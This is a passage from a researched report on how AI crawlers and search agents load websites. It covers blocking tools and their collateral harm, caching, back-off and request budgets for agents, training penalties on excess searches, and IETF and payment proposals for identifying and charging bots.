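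In January 2026, a COAR task group published a website of guidance that describes the available defences and how well each works, and invites managers to add their own experiences. Shearer, in *Dealing with AI Bots*, says the guidance's main conclusion is that there is "no 'silver bullet'", and that repositories will have to keep balancing protection against open access for people and machines. A month later, Allington-Smith and Salter (2026) discussed the problem on a mailing list for repository managers. Salter thought the hardest part was telling that a visitor wasn't human.

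Blocking can also harm institutions that never chose to block anyone. Amell (2025) cites a report that the Internet Archive could no longer save pages from MIT Press, a major open-access publisher, because of Cloudflare's blocking. Cloudflare also mistook a school for a bot and locked it out of a collection in Weinberg's survey. The collection's staff could not exempt an individual address, so they could only tell the school to contact Cloudflare. They believed most people who were wrongly blocked never complained.

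People who use unusual software have similar trouble with Anubis, which normally requires JavaScript. Ormandy lost access to the kernel's mailing-list archive because he wasn't using a desktop browser. Duke University Libraries' *Impact of bots* says that people with a "common browser configuration" get through normally, and suggests that only visitors from outside the university's network will see the challenge, which spares Duke's students and staff but not the public.

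Rate limits on public databases also block legitimate users. A federated query combines data from several databases, for example by matching proteins in one with diseases in another. The software splits the query into many small requests and sends them in quick succession, which makes one researcher look like a scraper. In *Did AI Crawlers Kill SPARQL Federation?*, Taelman and Crum (2026) report that three example queries on their website, which used to work, now fail within a second. The databases return code 429 ("too many requests") after 30 to 116 requests. The reply from one of them, UniProt, specifies a ten-second wait. The UniProt query failed after roughly 34 requests. If UniProt allowed that many every ten seconds, a query that needed 1,000 would take about five minutes. Taelman and Crum caution that they tested only a few queries and that the databases' owners have not yet confirmed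 that AI crawlers are the reason for the limits.

The Wikidata query service has blocked federated queries for a different reason. Wikimedia requires programs to identify themselves, but a federated query arrives from another database's server, which often gave no acceptable name. Wikimedia's *Find a solution for SPARQL federation that is blocked* records that engineers exempted the service from the rule in 2025 and ended the exemption in February 2026. One researcher's queries then stopped working. He added a name to his script, but this didn't help because the name had to come from the database server. His queries worked again after he upgraded that server's software.

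The same record shows how hard it is to block accurately during an emergency. When scrapers overwhelmed the service in January 2026, an engineer blocked bot traffic, then relaxed the rule because the number of queries had fallen too sharply. When the scrapers returned, he restored the strict rule. It blocked a volunteer's program that sent two requests an hour, and the volunteer received an error message with a request to respect the site's robot policy. The engineer apologised, said he had acted hastily because the service was completely down, and loosened the rule twice more. The volunteer got his access back because he knew where to complain and the engineers replied.

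### News sites and the Internet Archive

Many news publishers have restricted the Internet Archive's crawlers, which do them little harm, because they fear that AI companies could take their articles from the Wayback Machine, the archive's collection of old web pages. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, found 382 news sites whose robots.txt files disallowed at least one of the archive's bots in May 2026. Of these, 342 were local, and five of the largest American newspaper chains owned many of them. The January count was 241, but part of the increase may be because the May count covered more sites and bot names.

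The publishers' motive is to control how others use their work. No publisher had confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company had taken its articles from the archive, and their article doesn't mention complaints from publishers about the load from the archive's crawler. Other news sites have a similar reason for blocking AI companies directly. Nakashima describes how a newsroom in the San Francisco Bay Area found a way to block bots that had ignored robots.txt, and complains that AI services reuse journalism without giving credit (*AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign*, 2026).

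The restrictions harm people who depend on old local news. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with few surviving newspapers, relies on the archive for articles from outlets that have closed. Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026) compares the publishers to a newspaper that forbids libraries to keep copies. Others are more sympathetic to the publishers. Nieman Lab quotes J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, who called the result terrible but rational because AI scraping has broken the informal understanding that made such archives possible.

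These restrictions could add to the load on news sites. Any number of researchers can use one archived copy, but without it, each may send a program to the publisher's server. The archive has also had load problems. According to Amell, a bot that tried to copy its scanned text in bulk briefly interrupted access worldwide in 2023. The archive now limits bulk downloads.

### Whether the load falls or moves

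A successful block protects the site, but it reduces the total load on the web only if the scraper then sends fewer requests overall. Ryabitsev believes the bots moved on to easier targets when his team first installed Anubis. He also describes swarms that overwhelm one site, go to another while the first recovers, and then return. He infers this from his own site's traffic, and nobody seems to have tracked a scraper from a site that blocked it to another.

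The effect of blocking on total load depends on what limits the scraper. Suppose a scraper can send 10 million requests a day and divides them equally among 100 sites, or 100,000 each. If half the sites block it and it keeps working at full capacity, the others receive 200,000 each and the total stays the same. If it needs only one copy of each site, the total falls because it has half as many sites to read. The kernel's code site is closer to the first case because its pages are practically endless, while a museum site with a few thousand pages is closer to the second, unless its search page generates endless new addresses.

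Sites' capacity may also limit how much scrapers can take. Duke's librarians found that bots seemed to use up any capacity the library added. If a scraper already takes as much as every server can supply, blocking it at one site won't increase the load on the others.

Some blocked scrapers keep sending requests. The bots in *Self hosting self defense* kept loading the challenge page, which took less work to serve because the server could send it from memory instead of generating a page of code. At the kernel's site, Anubis turns away about 4 million requests a day, and the servers still have to answer all of them, at an average of 46 a second.

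Site owners can also easily credit a defence with a drop in bot traffic that has another cause. Bots left the small code host because its owner had made the code private, so they received only "not found" errors. The owner at first thought that robots.txt had driven them away, but they later came back.

When blocking shifts load to other sites, it probably goes to those whose owners have less time or skill to defend them. An owner who installs Anubis or pays for a filter has no reason to consider this and usually can't tell whether it has happened. Blocking can therefore create an externality of its own. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing blanket blocks with rate limits for agents that act for people, on the principle that an agent should have the same access as the person who sent it. The proposal would cover only agents that identify themselves.

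## How agents could be built to limit their load

An operator that changes its own software reduces the load on every site its agents visit, including sites whose owners have no time to set up a filter, while blocking protects only one site at a time. Most of the techniques are decades old, and several would also save the operator money. They won't reduce the load from scrapers whose operators don't care about it.

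### Downloading collections whole

Training crawlers could avoid most page requests by copying collections in bulk. Git already makes this efficient for code. After a first `git clone`, a client can run `git fetch`, which tells the server which commits the client already has, and the server sends only the missing ones. This also works between forks, so a crawler with one copy of the Linux kernel could add each further fork by downloading only the commits unique to that fork. After 922 downloads, it would have the content of all 1.4 billion commit pages. The server still has to work out which commits are missing and pack them, so the crawler's operator should keep its copy and update it occasionally instead of cloning again.

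A wiki or library catalogue can publish a database dump, a file containing the text of every page. Sending it takes bandwidth but almost no processor time, because the server prepares it once for everyone. Wikimedia publishes such dumps, but many bots still scrape the pages. A company that prefers one tool for many sites could still send far fewer requests. Thousands of wikis use MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, which can return the text of up to 50 pages per request.

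Companies can also share a crawl. Common Crawl publishes a new collection of billions of pages roughly every month. If 30 companies each crawl a site with a million pages, its server receives 30 million requests, compared with one million if they all use a shared crawl. But Common Crawl takes only a sample of most large sites, and many publishers disallow its crawler. A company that wants fuller or fresher text than its competitors still has a reason to run its own crawl.

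Live questions usually need a fresher copy of a page, but a search service can act as the shared crawler for them. *From Crawled to Published* (Chen, Bilal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Tavily, which fetches a page once and answers later queries from its own copy.

### Reusing pages between customers

Several large AI companies already save a page fetched for one customer and reuse it for others. Chen and colleagues tested this by having one customer ask about a page on the researchers' server and another ask for a different detail from the same page. If the second answer was correct and the server had received no new request, the service must have reused its copy. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did this in every completed trial through their APIs. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat always shared pages between users, Grok sometimes did, and Gemini reused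 a page only for the same user. DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again every time.

OpenAI keeps a copy for about 30 minutes. If 1,000 people ask about a page in that time, the site receives one request instead of 1,000, a saving of 99.9%. More generally, suppose a copy lasts for a time *T* and people ask about the page at random, *q* times per unit of time on average. Each fetch then answers the question that caused it and about *qT* more, so

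*share of questions that reach the site = 1 ÷ (1 + qT)*

| Questions about the page | Share that reach the site, 30-minute copy | Share that reach the site, one-day copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 every half hour | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 1 every half hour | 50% | 2% |
| 1 a day | 98% | 50% |
| 1 a month | 99.9% | 97% |

Reusing pages that have already been fetched saves almost nothing on rarely read pages, which are also the pages a site's cache is least likely to hold. On a site with a good cache, most of the requests that reuse avoids would have taken little work to answer. Reuse helps much more on a small site without a good cache, such as a council's website during a local emergency.

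Caching can make answers out of date. Every 45 minutes for about three days, Chen and colleagues asked each service for numbers that rise constantly, such as the length of a blockchain. OpenAI's answers were typically about an hour out of date, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about 11, while Google's were nearly current. Services also cache failures. After the researchers repaired a broken page, Anthropic's service kept reporting it as broken for the rest of the test, up to about 11 hours. This reduces requests to a failing server, but it also keeps a page out of answers after it has been repaired.

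A site can use the Cache-Control header to limit the age of copies, but OpenAI and xAI ignored every setting the researchers tried. Anthropic ignored them too until mid-October 2026, when it began to fetch pages marked "no-store" afresh for each question. Obeying the header would add little load on a busy page. If the council allowed copies to last one minute, 1,000 questions in half an hour would cause about 30 fetches, 97% fewer than fetching the page for every question. No answer would rely on a copy more than a minute old.

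An agent could also keep its copy of a page for longer and check with the server whether the page has changed. In the researchers' tests, only Le Chat did this, and only once. The check saves processor time only if the site's software can detect that nothing has changed without building the page.

Agents could also reduce load in smaller ways. Newsletters often add a tag to their links so that the sender can count clicks. Anthropic recognised a page with such a tag as one it already had, but OpenAI and xAI fetched it again. xAI usually makes six requests per question, so a site sends about 12 megabytes for a 2-megabyte page, although xAI reads only the first half megabyte. OpenAI downloaded Markdown and Word files in full before rejecting them for their file type, which a server sends before the file itself.

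Agents can reuse their own results within a task. Hua and Xiao recorded an agent answering questions from a stored copy of Wikipedia, and 30.5% of its searches after the first exactly repeated an earlier one. A simple list of past searches would have avoided all of these repeats.

### Waiting before trying again

Retries add to the load that caused the failure. *RetryGuard* (2025), a study of cloud applications, calculates that once demand exceeds capacity, the traffic from refused requests grows in proportion to the number of retries. If a server that can handle 100 requests a second receives 120, at least 20 fail. If each of those 20 is retried five times, the server receives another 100 requests.

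The usual remedy is exponential back-off, in which a client doubles its waiting time after each failure, for example from one second to two, four and eight, up to some maximum. The waits also need random variation, because clients that failed together will otherwise retry together. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes a test in which 100 clients switched at once to a backup AI service with a low rate limit. Each waited exactly two seconds after a refusal, so they all retried at the same moment and the service never recovered. With exponential back-off and random variation, the test finished without a dropped connection.

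When a server sends Retry-After, an agent should wait at least that long and then add a random delay. If 1,000 agents each add a random delay of up to 50 seconds, the server gets about 20 requests a second instead of 1,000 at once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also recommends capping retries as a share of all traffic. With a cap of 10%, an operator that sends 900 first attempts a second could add at most 100 retries a second, even if every attempt failed.

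With back-off alone, each client lacks direct information about how busy the others are. *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting* (Farkiani, Liu and Crowley, 2025) tested two improvements by replaying 800 requests from a real search page's log against a rate-limited server. In the first, clients sped up after each success and halved their rate after each refusal. They received 70% fewer refusals than with plain exponential back-off but took 21% longer to finish. In the second, clients also reported refusals to a shared server, which sent back information about how busy all the clients were. This cut refusals by 93%, but the work took 28% longer. Neither method required the rate-limited service to cooperate, so AI companies could adopt either one without waiting for websites.

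These methods reduce failed attempts and spread the rest over time. If demand from agents exceeds a server's capacity all day, the agents must also fetch fewer pages.

### One budget for each site

A token bucket is a simple way to cap a program's requests while allowing short bursts. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second until it is full. Each request uses one token, and the program has to wait when the bucket is empty. In *t* seconds it can spend the *b* tokens it may have started with and the *rt* tokens that arrive, so it can send at most

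*b + rt requests*

With *b* = 10 and *r* = 1, a program can send up to 70 requests in a minute. But if an operator runs *N* agents and gives each its own bucket, together they can send up to *N*(*b* + *rt*) requests in *t* seconds. For 1,000 agents this is 70,000 requests in a minute, of which 10,000 can arrive at once, even though every agent stays within its limit.

The operator therefore needs one bucket per site, shared by all its agents. *HiveMind* (2026) does something similar for agents that use the same AI model service. The agents send their requests through one program, which reads the remaining quota and any Retry-After header in each reply and pauses them when little capacity is left. The program also raises the number of simultaneous requests in small steps when replies are fast and halves it when they are slow, a method borrowed from TCP, the protocol that regulates most internet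 connections. Websites rarely publish a quota, but any client can measure how long a reply takes.

Deciding what counts as one site is harder. A bucket for each web address would have treated museum-digital's roughly 80 sub-sites as separate, although they shared a server. A bucket for each network address would avoid this, but would group unrelated sites that share a Cloudflare address. Counting requests also ignores how much work each one takes, which was the problem in the Wikidata outage. An operator could deduct more tokens for requests that take longer to answer.

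To share a bucket, agents that run on people's own computers would have to tell the operator which sites they are about to visit, and many users would object to that. These agents could still use the version of Farkiani's method that needs no shared server.

A shared bucket also covers only one operator. TCP's rule can help when there are several operators, because senders that all slow down at signs of congestion tend towards equal shares of the capacity without communicating. But a crawler that ignores the rule gets the capacity the others give up.

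### What training rewards

Limits of this kind restrain an agent's requests, but its training determines how many pages it tries to read. Developers commonly train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question many times, a program scores the answers, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. If the score depends only on the answer, extra searches may improve it and carry no penalty.

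In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only for correct answers, and it soon searched for almost every question, including those it could answer from memory. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence to answer. When they penalized each search by a fixed amount, the model stopped making searches it needed, and its performance collapsed.

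They then penalised only unnecessary searches. For a question the model could answer from memory, every search reduced the score. For other questions, the penalty was

*a × (searches made − fewest searches in any correct attempt)*

where *a* sets its strength. It applied only to fully correct answers, and only after the model had learned to search well. Across seven sets of questions, the larger of their two models averaged 0.97 searches per question and answered 48.7% correctly. The most accurate competing method answered 49.8% but used 2.19 searches, so the new method cut searches by more than half for a loss of about one percentage point.

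Similarly, *LightSearcher* (2025) penalises searches beyond the fewest that produced a good answer, and *CRISP* (2026) rewards correct attempts more when a larger share of their steps was needed. But *LexiHorizon* (Nong, Wen and Liu, 2026) encouraged tool use, because hard questions often require many differently worded searches. It added a bonus for each use, up to 15% of the score for correctness at 30 uses, but only when the answer earned some credit. The trained model answered up to 8.7 percentage points more questions correctly than the original, though the bonus was only one of several changes. Training used the live web and made 16 attempts at each question. At 30 tool uses per attempt, one question would take 480 uses, although some of these would run calculations instead of opening pages.

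Both approaches can make sense, since a model that wastes searches on easy questions may give up too early on hard ones. Neither approach includes the load on websites in its score. Tang and colleagues wanted to save the developer time and computing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) likewise measures efficiency by the cost and duration of searching. These aims only partly match a site owner's interests. One method in the survey saves time by splitting a question into searches that run simultaneously, which can send a site the same number of requests in a shorter burst. *PatchScout* (2026), a research agent that collects data from the web, made 344,588 fetches to visit 280,000 pages, and its developers report the average delay that fetching added to their own work. The agent does avoid some unnecessary requests by not retrying fetches that fail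 with "forbidden" or "not found" errors, which made up about 80% of its failures.

A developer could account for the load on sites by subtracting a small amount from an agent's score for each request that leaves the operator's network, and more for requests that the site is slow to answer. The penalty would have to count requests rather than searches, because one search can cause several requests. Publishing requests per task beside accuracy would be easier, and would let customers compare agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reports anecdotal accounts from website operators that an agent answering one query may cause 20 times as much traffic as a person. If that figure is right, an agent that halved its requests would still cause ten times as much traffic as a person.

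### Labels for requests and passages instead of pages

Other proposals need sites to change as well. Chen and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a header that marks a request as essential to the answer or exploratory, so that an overloaded server could answer the essential requests first. Accurate labels would help both the site and the agents' users, but each operator would gain by marking everything essential. A site would probably have to limit how many essential requests it accepted from each operator.

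Chen, Bilal and colleagues propose that publishers serve passages instead of whole pages. Each publisher would run a server that stores its text in short passages and searches them by meaning. An agent would use a shared directory to find publishers that cover its subject, send them its question, and receive only the relevant passages. A prototype with ten servers moved 2.9 to 41 times less data per question than an agent searching the public web, and answered up to 4.2 times as many questions correctly. The accuracy comparison favours the prototype because the researchers had loaded its servers with the documents that contained the answers.

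A server may send less data without doing less work. It has to search its passages for each new question, and an ordinary cache can't hold the reply to a question nobody has asked before. Each part of a question could also go to as many as five of the ten servers. The experiment measured data and accuracy, not processor time, so it doesn't show whether a small site would be better off. Publishers would gain control over their text and a way to charge for it, but a volunteer who already struggles to maintain one server would have another to run unless a hosting company took it on.

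Hua and Xiao propose moving this work to a shared network, which they call a Semantics Delivery Network. Participating sites would supply their pages, and the network would divide them into passages, index them and answer agents' questions from machines near the agents. To estimate how much data this could save, they ran 100 real queries and downloaded the top five results for each. In the median case, an agent would use 7.1 kilobytes of text out of 761 kilobytes of page code.

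They also replayed their recorded Wikipedia searches through simulated caches. A cache holding 1.34 megabytes of passages answered 74% of requests, while a cache of whole articles needed about 100 megabytes to do as well. At equal sizes, the passage cache requested 13 to 41 times less data from the original site. Nobody has yet tested the network on live websites, where pages change and copies expire, so the real saving would probably be smaller.

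Sites would handle less traffic, AI companies would process less text, and the network's owner could charge both. Hua and Xiao expect payment to be the main obstacle, since neither side will pay just because the other uses the network.

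## Identity, common rules and payment for access

A site's owner can hold a bot's operator to a limit, or bill it, only after identifying it. A bot's name and network address don't reliably identify the operator, so one IETF working group is designing a signature for bots. Another is standardising how sites state what AI companies may do with their pages. Cloudflare and others are building payment systems.

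### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth relies on a pair of digital keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the procedure. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

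1. The operator publishes its public key on its own website, in a file called a key directory.
2. For each request, the agent signs a short text containing the name of the site it is visiting, the address of the key directory, and the times when the signature was made and will expire. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours.
3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which hold the signature, a list of what it covers, and the directory's address.
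4. The site fetches the directory if it has no copy, and uses the key to check the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the site applies the policy its owner has chosen for that operator, such as a rate limit, a block or free access.

The directory's address is the operator's identity, so sites can still recognize the operator after it replaces its keys. Identification no longer depends on the agent's network address. A site could, for example, apply one limit to all of ChatGPT-User's addresses without trusting the name in the User-Agent. Small operators who rent cloud servers could also identify themselves without buying their own block of addresses, which is expensive.

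Checking a signature takes little work. Chowdhury found that terms.txt, which uses these signatures, added 0.20 to 0.65 milliseconds to each request. A commit page on the Linux kernel's code site takes roughly a thousand times as long to produce. The scheme creates a new risk, because a hostile client can name a directory that is enormous or very slow to load. Meunier and Major advise sites to limit the size of the directories they fetch and how long they spend fetching them.

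A signature that covers only the site's name is valid for every page on that site until it expires. Anyone who sees the signature, such as the owner of a machine that relays the request, can use it to send other requests in the operator's name. An agent can prevent most of this by signing the page's address as well, but the draft leaves that optional.

### Bots that refuse to sign

Signing is voluntary, and ordinary browsers don't do it. Meunier and Major write that a site therefore can't tell from an unsigned request whether the sender is a person, a bot or someone hiding. A scraper that poses as a browser can carry on as before. The charter of the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group excludes work on telling such bots apart from people.

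A site can answer an unsigned request with code 403 and ask for a signature, but doing this on every page would drive away its readers. Chowdhury suggests requiring signatures only on pages that take a lot of computing power to serve. The kernel's site, for example, could show single commits to everyone and reserve comparisons between commits for signed agents and people who log in. This would work even against residential proxies, because the site would refuse unsigned requests for those pages wherever they came from, but it would also shut out readers without an account.

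A valid signature doesn't show that an agent is harmless, and Meunier and Major acknowledge that an operator can abandon one identity and create another. If a site allows every new identity one page a second, a scraper with 50 domain names gets 50 pages a second. The site's owner could start newcomers on a very low limit and raise it as they prove reliable, but that would favour established companies.

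### Who keeps the list of accepted bots

The charter also excludes assigning reputations, so each site has to decide which signed bots to trust. Owners of small sites have little time to vet hundreds of operators and would probably use a list from Cloudflare or a similar company. A bot missing from that list could lose access to a large part of the web.

This prospect dominated the group's meeting in Montreal in November 2025. According to minutes from the IETF (2025), Daniel Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, which tests products for shoppers and wants its bot to see the prices an anonymous customer would see. He feared that if disguised bots kept evading sites, the scheme would mainly create a "fast lane" for well-resourced companies. Mark Nottingham saw a risk of centralisation, because some bots would build up reputations over time. Alissa Cooper questioned whether identity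 was a good guide to behaviour. Meunier replied that he also wanted fair access for bots. The chairs dropped the detailed sessions they had planned and acknowledged that many people at the meeting disagreed with the charter.

Eric Rescorla proposed at the same meeting that the group ask how to protect sites from bots that generate high traffic, rather than how to distinguish one bot from another. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a way to do this. A bot first registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that the bot meets a published policy and issues an endorsement. The bot then uses a zero-knowledge proof, a method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, to show a site that it holds a valid endorsement and hasn't already used it there in the current period. In return it gets a credential for a fixed amount of use. The site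 knows which anchor endorsed the bot but not which bot it is, so the site cannot single out a bot run by a critic or a competitor.

A bot can register more than once if registration is cheap, which weakens the scheme. The kernel's site serves scrapers about 2 million commit pages a day. If each credential allowed 1,000 pages a day, one scraper fetching that many pages would need 2,000 credentials. At $100 per registration, an example policy in the draft, they would cost $200,000. That would put off someone who wanted only the kernel's pages. But an endorsement works on any site that accepts the anchor, so an operator that scrapes thousands of sites could spread the cost. Even without duplicate registrations, 2,000 honest bots with one credential each would put the same load on the server.

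The worry about gatekeepers remains even with anonymity. Rescorla and Barnes want bots to need only a few credentials, which is easiest with a small number of anchors. They think a large content delivery network could act as an anchor but doubt that small sites could, because bots would not bother to register with them. They published the draft for early discussion and warn that it has not had a significant security analysis.

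### The state of the IETF's work

The Web Bot Auth group had planned to send its main specification to the IETF's leadership in April 2026. It did not adopt the signature draft until September 1, so a finished standard is still some time away.

The second group is working on a way to state what AI companies may do with a page once they have it. Its charter, IETF's *AI Preferences*, excludes enforcing those preferences and checking who a crawler is. By March 2026 the group had removed many contentious terms from its list of uses, according to meeting notes (IETF, 2026). *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) describes the August version, which has only two categories, training AI models and search. The text does not reflect the group's consensus, according to a notice at the top.

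These preferences would do little to reduce load. A site that writes "train-ai=n, search=y" forbids training but allows search, so a crawler that builds a search index still has to fetch every page. The search category excludes summaries. When an AI search agent fetches a page to write an answer, this use seems to fall under neither category, and the site has no agreed way to allow or forbid it.

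EFF (2026) objects to both groups' work. It warns that signatures could shut out bots that haven't paid, and it fears that preferences about AI could become legally binding in some countries, which would let publishers veto lawful uses such as research and tools for disabled readers. The objection to AI preferences is the stronger one with respect to load, since sites would gain control over how others use their pages without reducing the load on their servers.

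Only one of the drafts deals directly with how much load a crawler may put on a server. In *Crawler best practices*, Illyes, Kühlewind and Kohn (2026) write that crawlers must not interfere with a site's normal operation. They write that crawlers should slow down when the server returns errors, and preferably also when it responds more slowly than usual. Crawlers should also record the pages they have visited, crawl at quiet times of day where possible, and avoid fetching the same page too often. This guidance covers much of what EFF asked of bot operators in 2025.

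The details of the draft by Illyes and colleagues are weaker than its principle. It requires crawlers to respond to error codes beginning with 5, such as 503, but not to 429, the code for "too many requests", and it doesn't mention the Retry-After header. It tells crawlers to follow the speed limits in the robots.txt standard, but that standard doesn't contain any. It also defines a crawler as a program that sends requests without a person directly starting each one. OpenAI could therefore argue that the rules don't apply to ChatGPT-User, as it already does for robots.txt.

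The crawler best practices draft by Illyes and colleagues has no official standing. It never became a working group document, and version 04 expired on October 11, 2026. A copy they prepared for the Web Bot Auth group was due to expire on October 23. The IETF (2026) agenda for the group's July meeting allotted 40 minutes to each of the two authentication drafts and 15 minutes, "as time permits", to crawler best practices.

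### A limit on total load

None of these drafts limits the total load that bots may put on a site. The closest provision is one draft's advice that crawlers slow down when replies take longer. In the earlier queueing example, the mean response time rises from 0.1 seconds with 70 crawlers to 1 second with 79. If every crawler detected the delay and slowed down, the total load would fall before the server failed, and no crawler would need a count of the others. But the draft only recommends this. It does require crawlers to respond to server errors, but by the time those appear, the site is already in trouble.

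Signatures would let a site enforce a total limit itself. Its owner could set aside part of the server for bots and divide it among the operators who are active at the time:

*limit for each operator = capacity set aside for bots ÷ number of active operators*

A site whose server can compute 20 pages a second might reserve 12 for people and eight for signed bots. With 16 active operators, each would get one page every two seconds. If another 16 arrived, each operator's share would halve. Knowing who uses a resource is one of the conditions Ostrom found in lasting commons, and here it would let the site adjust shares to the number of operators. The rule would still fail if one operator could pose as 16, and unsigned scrapers would compete with people for the other 12 pages.

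Chowdhury describes a companion draft that lets an operator publish a card stating its identity, purpose and expected request rate. To plan for load, a site could add up the rates of its regular visitors and see whether they were likely to cause a problem. The rates would be the operators' own estimates, and the total would not bind anyone.

### Wikimedia's requirement that programs name themselves

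Wikimedia already enforces a simpler identity rule. Programs must give a meaningful User-Agent, and since 2025 its servers have refused more of those that don't. However, the server can check little about the sender. The rule blocked federated queries, and according to the bug report about them, Wikimedia contributors found that the name "Oxigraph/0.5.0" was enough to get a query through. Oxigraph is a database program, so its name doesn't reveal who sent the query.

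A scraper could pass the same test by copying an acceptable name. The rule is more useful with cooperative users, because engineers can tell their traffic apart and contact the person responsible. For this reason, one Wikimedia engineer wanted organisations that run their own copy of the query software to stop using its default name. The staff also postponed the end of the query service's exemption to give people more time to adapt. This approach is reasonable for researchers and volunteers, but it would have done nothing about the scraper that Wikimedia's engineers missed in May.

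### Paying for each page

HTTP has long had a status code for payment, 402 ("Payment Required"), but websites hardly ever used it. Cloudflare adopted it for pay per crawl, a service that has been in private testing since July 2025. Site owners choose whether to allow, charge or block each crawler that Cloudflare can identify. A crawler that must pay receives code 402 instead of the page, and Cloudflare handles the sale if the crawler's operator accepts. In July 2026, Cloudflare announced an experiment with payment per use instead of per crawl, involving the AI search companies Ceramic.ai and You.com.

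Pay per crawl works only for sites whose traffic passes through Cloudflare. The owner of any server can post Chowdhury's terms.txt, a file that lists what each kind of bot may do in each part of the site and at what price. In his sample file, search crawlers read articles for free, training crawlers pay $0.002 a request, and agents pay $0.01 a request for premium pages, which are closed to training.

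An agent that wants a paid page first gets a voucher from a payment service. It then sends a signed request that includes the voucher and a declared purpose. The server checks the signature, compares the purpose with its terms, and confirms that nobody has spent the voucher. If all three checks pass, it returns the page with a signed receipt. Otherwise it refuses, or replies with code 402 and the price. The signature proves who declared the purpose, but not that the declaration is true. Chowdhury expects sites to compare what operators declare with what they later do, and to withdraw access from those who lie.

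His design may increase the load in one respect, because shared caches can't store pages that come with a receipt. The server marks these pages as private so that a cache doesn't send one operator's receipt to another. Signed requests for a popular article therefore go to the origin server every time. The extra work would matter little for the kernel's commit pages, which caches rarely hold, but more for a news site.

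### Whether the price reflects the load

A price corrects the externality only if it reflects the delay and expense that a request causes. Chowdhury uses $0.002 as an illustrative price for training crawlers. If a processor core costs $0.05 an hour, a page that takes two-thirds of a second costs about $0.00001 to produce, so that price is more than 200 times the computing cost. Publishers will set actual prices by what they think their text is worth.

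The same price can be far too low when the server is busy. Suppose everyone in the earlier queue would pay $20 to avoid an hour of waiting.

| Crawlers | Delay that one more request causes others | Value of that delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.08 seconds | $0.0004 |
| 70 | 0.9 seconds | $0.005 |
| 79 | 99 seconds | $0.55 |

A flat charge of $0.002 would be about five times too high with 50 crawlers and 275 times too low with 79. Because a server sends the price with each 402 reply, it could in principle charge more when it is busy. It could also charge more for pages that take longer to compute, and terms.txt already allows different prices for different parts of a site. A price that followed the load would be nearly zero at night on most sites, so it would bring in little money for publishers who want to be paid for their articles.

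Payment per fetch and payment per use also create different incentives. Chen and colleagues point out that a publisher paid per fetch is paid once even if the page serves many users. If 1,000 people ask ChatGPT about an article within half an hour and OpenAI fetches it once, a site charging $0.002 per fetch earns $0.002, while the same rate per use would earn it $2. The publisher may feel cheated, but the per-fetch charge matches the load, because the server did the work only once. It also gives OpenAI a reason to keep sharing copies between users, and would give xAI a reason to stop sending six requests per question. Payment per use compensates the publisher better but doesn't discourage wasteful fetching, so a publisher that wants to address both problems would need two charges.

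Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid service, sells a more efficient way to get Wikimedia content. Wikipedia's text is free to reuse, so customers pay for delivery. They can download whole collections or receive a continuous feed of changes, so they don't have to crawl millions of pages to find what is new. The foundation announced deals with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in January 2026. If these companies replace their crawls with the feed, the load will fall without a charge per request. A contract doesn't guarantee this, since other teams in the same company may keep scraping the pages, which remain free to everyone.

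### Three kinds of client

| Scheme | Large company that gives its name | Small firm using residential proxies | Agent on a person's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | One limit covers all its requests | No effect unless the site refuses unsigned visitors | Would probably need its developer's key |
| Anonymous credentials | Each credential has a limit | No effect unless the site refuses unsigned visitors | A limit without a name |
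| AI preferences | Restrict use, not requests | Easy to ignore | Restrict use, not requests |
| Crawler best practices | Useful if it complies | Easy to ignore | Mostly outside the definition |
| User-Agent policy | Gives the site a contact | A copied name passes | May name only the software |
| Payment per request | A reason to fetch less | A reason to stay hidden | Someone must pay for each page |

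These schemes suit a large company best, because it has a reputation to lose and can afford to sign and pay. But large companies don't always cooperate, as xAI's disguised fetcher shows. Sites would have to make signing worthwhile, for example by giving signed agents faster or fuller access.

Charging for access can make hiding more attractive to a firm that already uses residential proxies. If a proxy service costs $4 a gigabyte and a page without images is 50 kilobytes, the firm pays $0.0002 to fetch the page in secret, a tenth of the sample price for fetching it openly. A price close to the computing cost would not drive anyone into hiding, because it would be lower than the proxy fee, but a price that reflects the value of the text is more likely to do so. Publishers could respond by blocking unsigned traffic more strictly, but they would also block some readers by mistake.

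Signing requests works least well for agents that run on a person's own computer. Meunier and Major warn against giving each person a key, because sites could use it to track them. The developer could sign for all its users instead, but a private key stored on a million laptops would soon leak, and a central signing service would learn which sites people visit. Sites would also see all the developer's users as one client, so a few heavy users could exhaust the limit for everyone else. Anonymous credentials handle this better, though the total load still grows with the number of users.

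Payment is also a problem for personal agents. At $0.01 a page, an agent that opened 30 pages to compare hotels would spend 30 cents, while a person doing the same search in a browser would pay nothing. Terms.txt would let an agent prove that its user already subscribes to a site without revealing who the user is. This would help only on sites the user subscribes to, and most people visit far more sites than that.

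### Bills and lawsuits

Recent bills are mostly aimed at the harm of crawlers disguising themselves. The New York and federal disclosure bills would help a site apply its own limits on crawling but would not set any. Keller and Thomson allow that the IETF's AI preferences could gain legal force in some places. Even then, a company would violate a preference by how it used the text, not by how often it fetched it.

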